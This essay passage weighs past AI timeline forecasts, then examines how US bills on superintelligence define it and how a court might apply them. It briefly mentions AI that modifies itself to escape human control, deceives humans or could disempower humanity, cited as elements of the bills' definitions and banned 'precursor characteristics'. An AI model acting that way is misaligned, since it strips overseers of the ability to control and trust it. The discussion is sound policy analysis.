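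Morris lists other dates that Musk has missed. Musk had said for years that self-driving Teslas were coming soon, and he originally wanted SpaceX to fly to Mars by 2024. Tesla did release the Cybertruck, but more than two years late. A listener who knows this record should expect Musk's dates to be too early, but shouldn't conclude that his predictions never come true.

Altman's vague forecast is harder to judge. On the earliest reading it runs out in March 2030, but *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) quotes him adding in the same sentence that "it may take longer", so missing any particular date would not prove him wrong. His caution is to his credit, but it means he will never have much of a record on this question.

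Kurzweil made his forecast much easier to check in 2002, when he publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They agreed on the rules in advance. Bengio's opinion that ChatGPT was essentially passing the test doesn't settle the bet, because the bet's rules are much stricter.

Son has twice brought his date forward, from about 2047 to about 2034 and then to about 2028, each time long before the previous date could be tested. Good forecasters revise their dates when they learn more, and AI has progressed faster than many experts expected. But if a forecaster can foresee that new evidence will keep moving his date earlier, he should move it now. Two revisions are too few to show that Son failed to do this, and his latest date can be tested around 2028.

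The only forecast in SoftBank's 2015 slides whose date has passed was about hardware, something people could count, and it was quite accurate. Nvidia's largest processor in 2018 had about 21 billion transistors, and its successor in 2020 had 54 billion.

Some sceptics have predicted no better than Musk. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. Models could answer questions about such situations by the following year. His broader view that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence could still be right, but he chose this example to support it.

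The Olympiad forecast comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute organised in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so this result alone doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong. But the institute has since found that its median expert was underestimating progress on benchmarks, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

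Musk predicted too early a date for a machine that would surpass people at everything, and the sceptics underestimated how soon AI would succeed at particular tasks with clear right answers. Both mistakes make sense if AI improves fastest where its answers are easy to check. This record is a reason to discount both confident dates for superintelligence and claims that AI is decades from passing a particular test.

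### Could a court recognise a superintelligence?

Some legislators now treat superintelligence as a real machine that people might build. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and help Congress determine whether they could reach superintelligence. Developers that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation.

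A year later Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

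The definitions in these bills and petitions differ in important ways:

| Definition | Whom must the machine match or beat? | At how much? | By what margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The best humans | Virtually all cognitive domains | "Greatly" |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" |
| The institute's press release | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | Any |
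| Hawley's bill | Humans | Most domains | None, a match is enough |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | Humans | A broad range of domains or tasks | None, a match is enough |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | Humans | Most domains | Any |

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had more than 71,000 signatures by the time the bills were under discussion. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the source for the summary of Hawley's definition, adds that the machine must be able to operate by itself for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape human control.

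None of these definitions contains a multiplier. A machine slightly better than everyone at most cognitive tasks would be a superintelligence under the institute's press release, though it might be far less capable than the machine Son describes. Legislators have kept the literal idea of a machine that surpasses people, without the number.

The definition from 3 September could apply to machines that already exist. If "human" means an ordinary adult, the best systems of late 2026 arguably matched people across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that OpenAI was already developing a superintelligence, though few experts would have agreed. By 23 September the sponsors had raised the standard to exceeding humans across most domains, according to their announcement, which is reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

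A court would still have to decide which humans to compare the machine with. Judges do something similar in patent cases, where they ask whether an invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. A law on superintelligence could specify the median adult or the best expert in each domain. The choice matters a lot because a machine might be far better than the median adult at chemistry, law and translation without surpassing any leading chemist, lawyer or translator.

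"Most domains" is harder, because the answer depends on how one divides up mental work. A machine that beats people at mathematics and four other domains on a list of ten wins in only half of them, so it isn't a superintelligence. If the government replaces mathematics with algebra, geometry and number theory, the same machine wins in seven domains out of twelve and becomes illegal, although it hasn't changed. Legislators could avoid this by publishing a fixed list of tests, but companies would then know which tests their machines had to fail to stay legal.

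These problems matter more in criminal law than in a petition. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A ban on nuclear weapons is easier to enforce because inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with scientific advisers. Detailed tests from that department would give courts something more definite to apply than the word "superintelligence".

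The bill also covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, whether or not it outperforms people in most domains. This part of the definition addresses the danger the sponsors actually care about, but it's almost impossible to prove directly that an AI meets it. Nobody can let an AI try to overthrow the federal government to see whether it could, and the result would depend as much on the government's defences as on the AI. A court would probably have to choose between conflicting expert opinions about simulations.

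Other parts of the bill would be easier to apply. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Researchers can already test for these abilities. The terms would also need precise definitions, since "deceive humans" could cover a poker program that bluffs, but a court could apply a well-drafted version long before anyone built a superintelligence.

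The sponsors' interests deserve the same scrutiny as the companies'. The Los Angeles Times gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and reported that politicians were rushing out AI proposals before the midterm elections and the 2028 presidential campaign. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policies. Sponsors risk little by proposing a bill that probably won't pass, so the proposal is weak evidence of what they believe. But they had to define superintelligence in writing, which Son and Wang have never done in terms a court could use.

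Petitioners have exaggerated as well. The institute found in a poll that 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development of AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Some of the 95% may have had no opinion, and others may want the race with a few rules. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, but none of the institute's definitions mentions control. Another signatory, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, seems to have had a quite different machine in mind. He thinks technology companies use the word to mean AI that imitates people and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads".

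Roll Call reported that President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The next day, Casar complained that Trump wanted to encourage a technology that experts were warning could kill countless people. Trump may have meant little more than AI in general, but Casar meant a machine that his bill would make it a crime to build.
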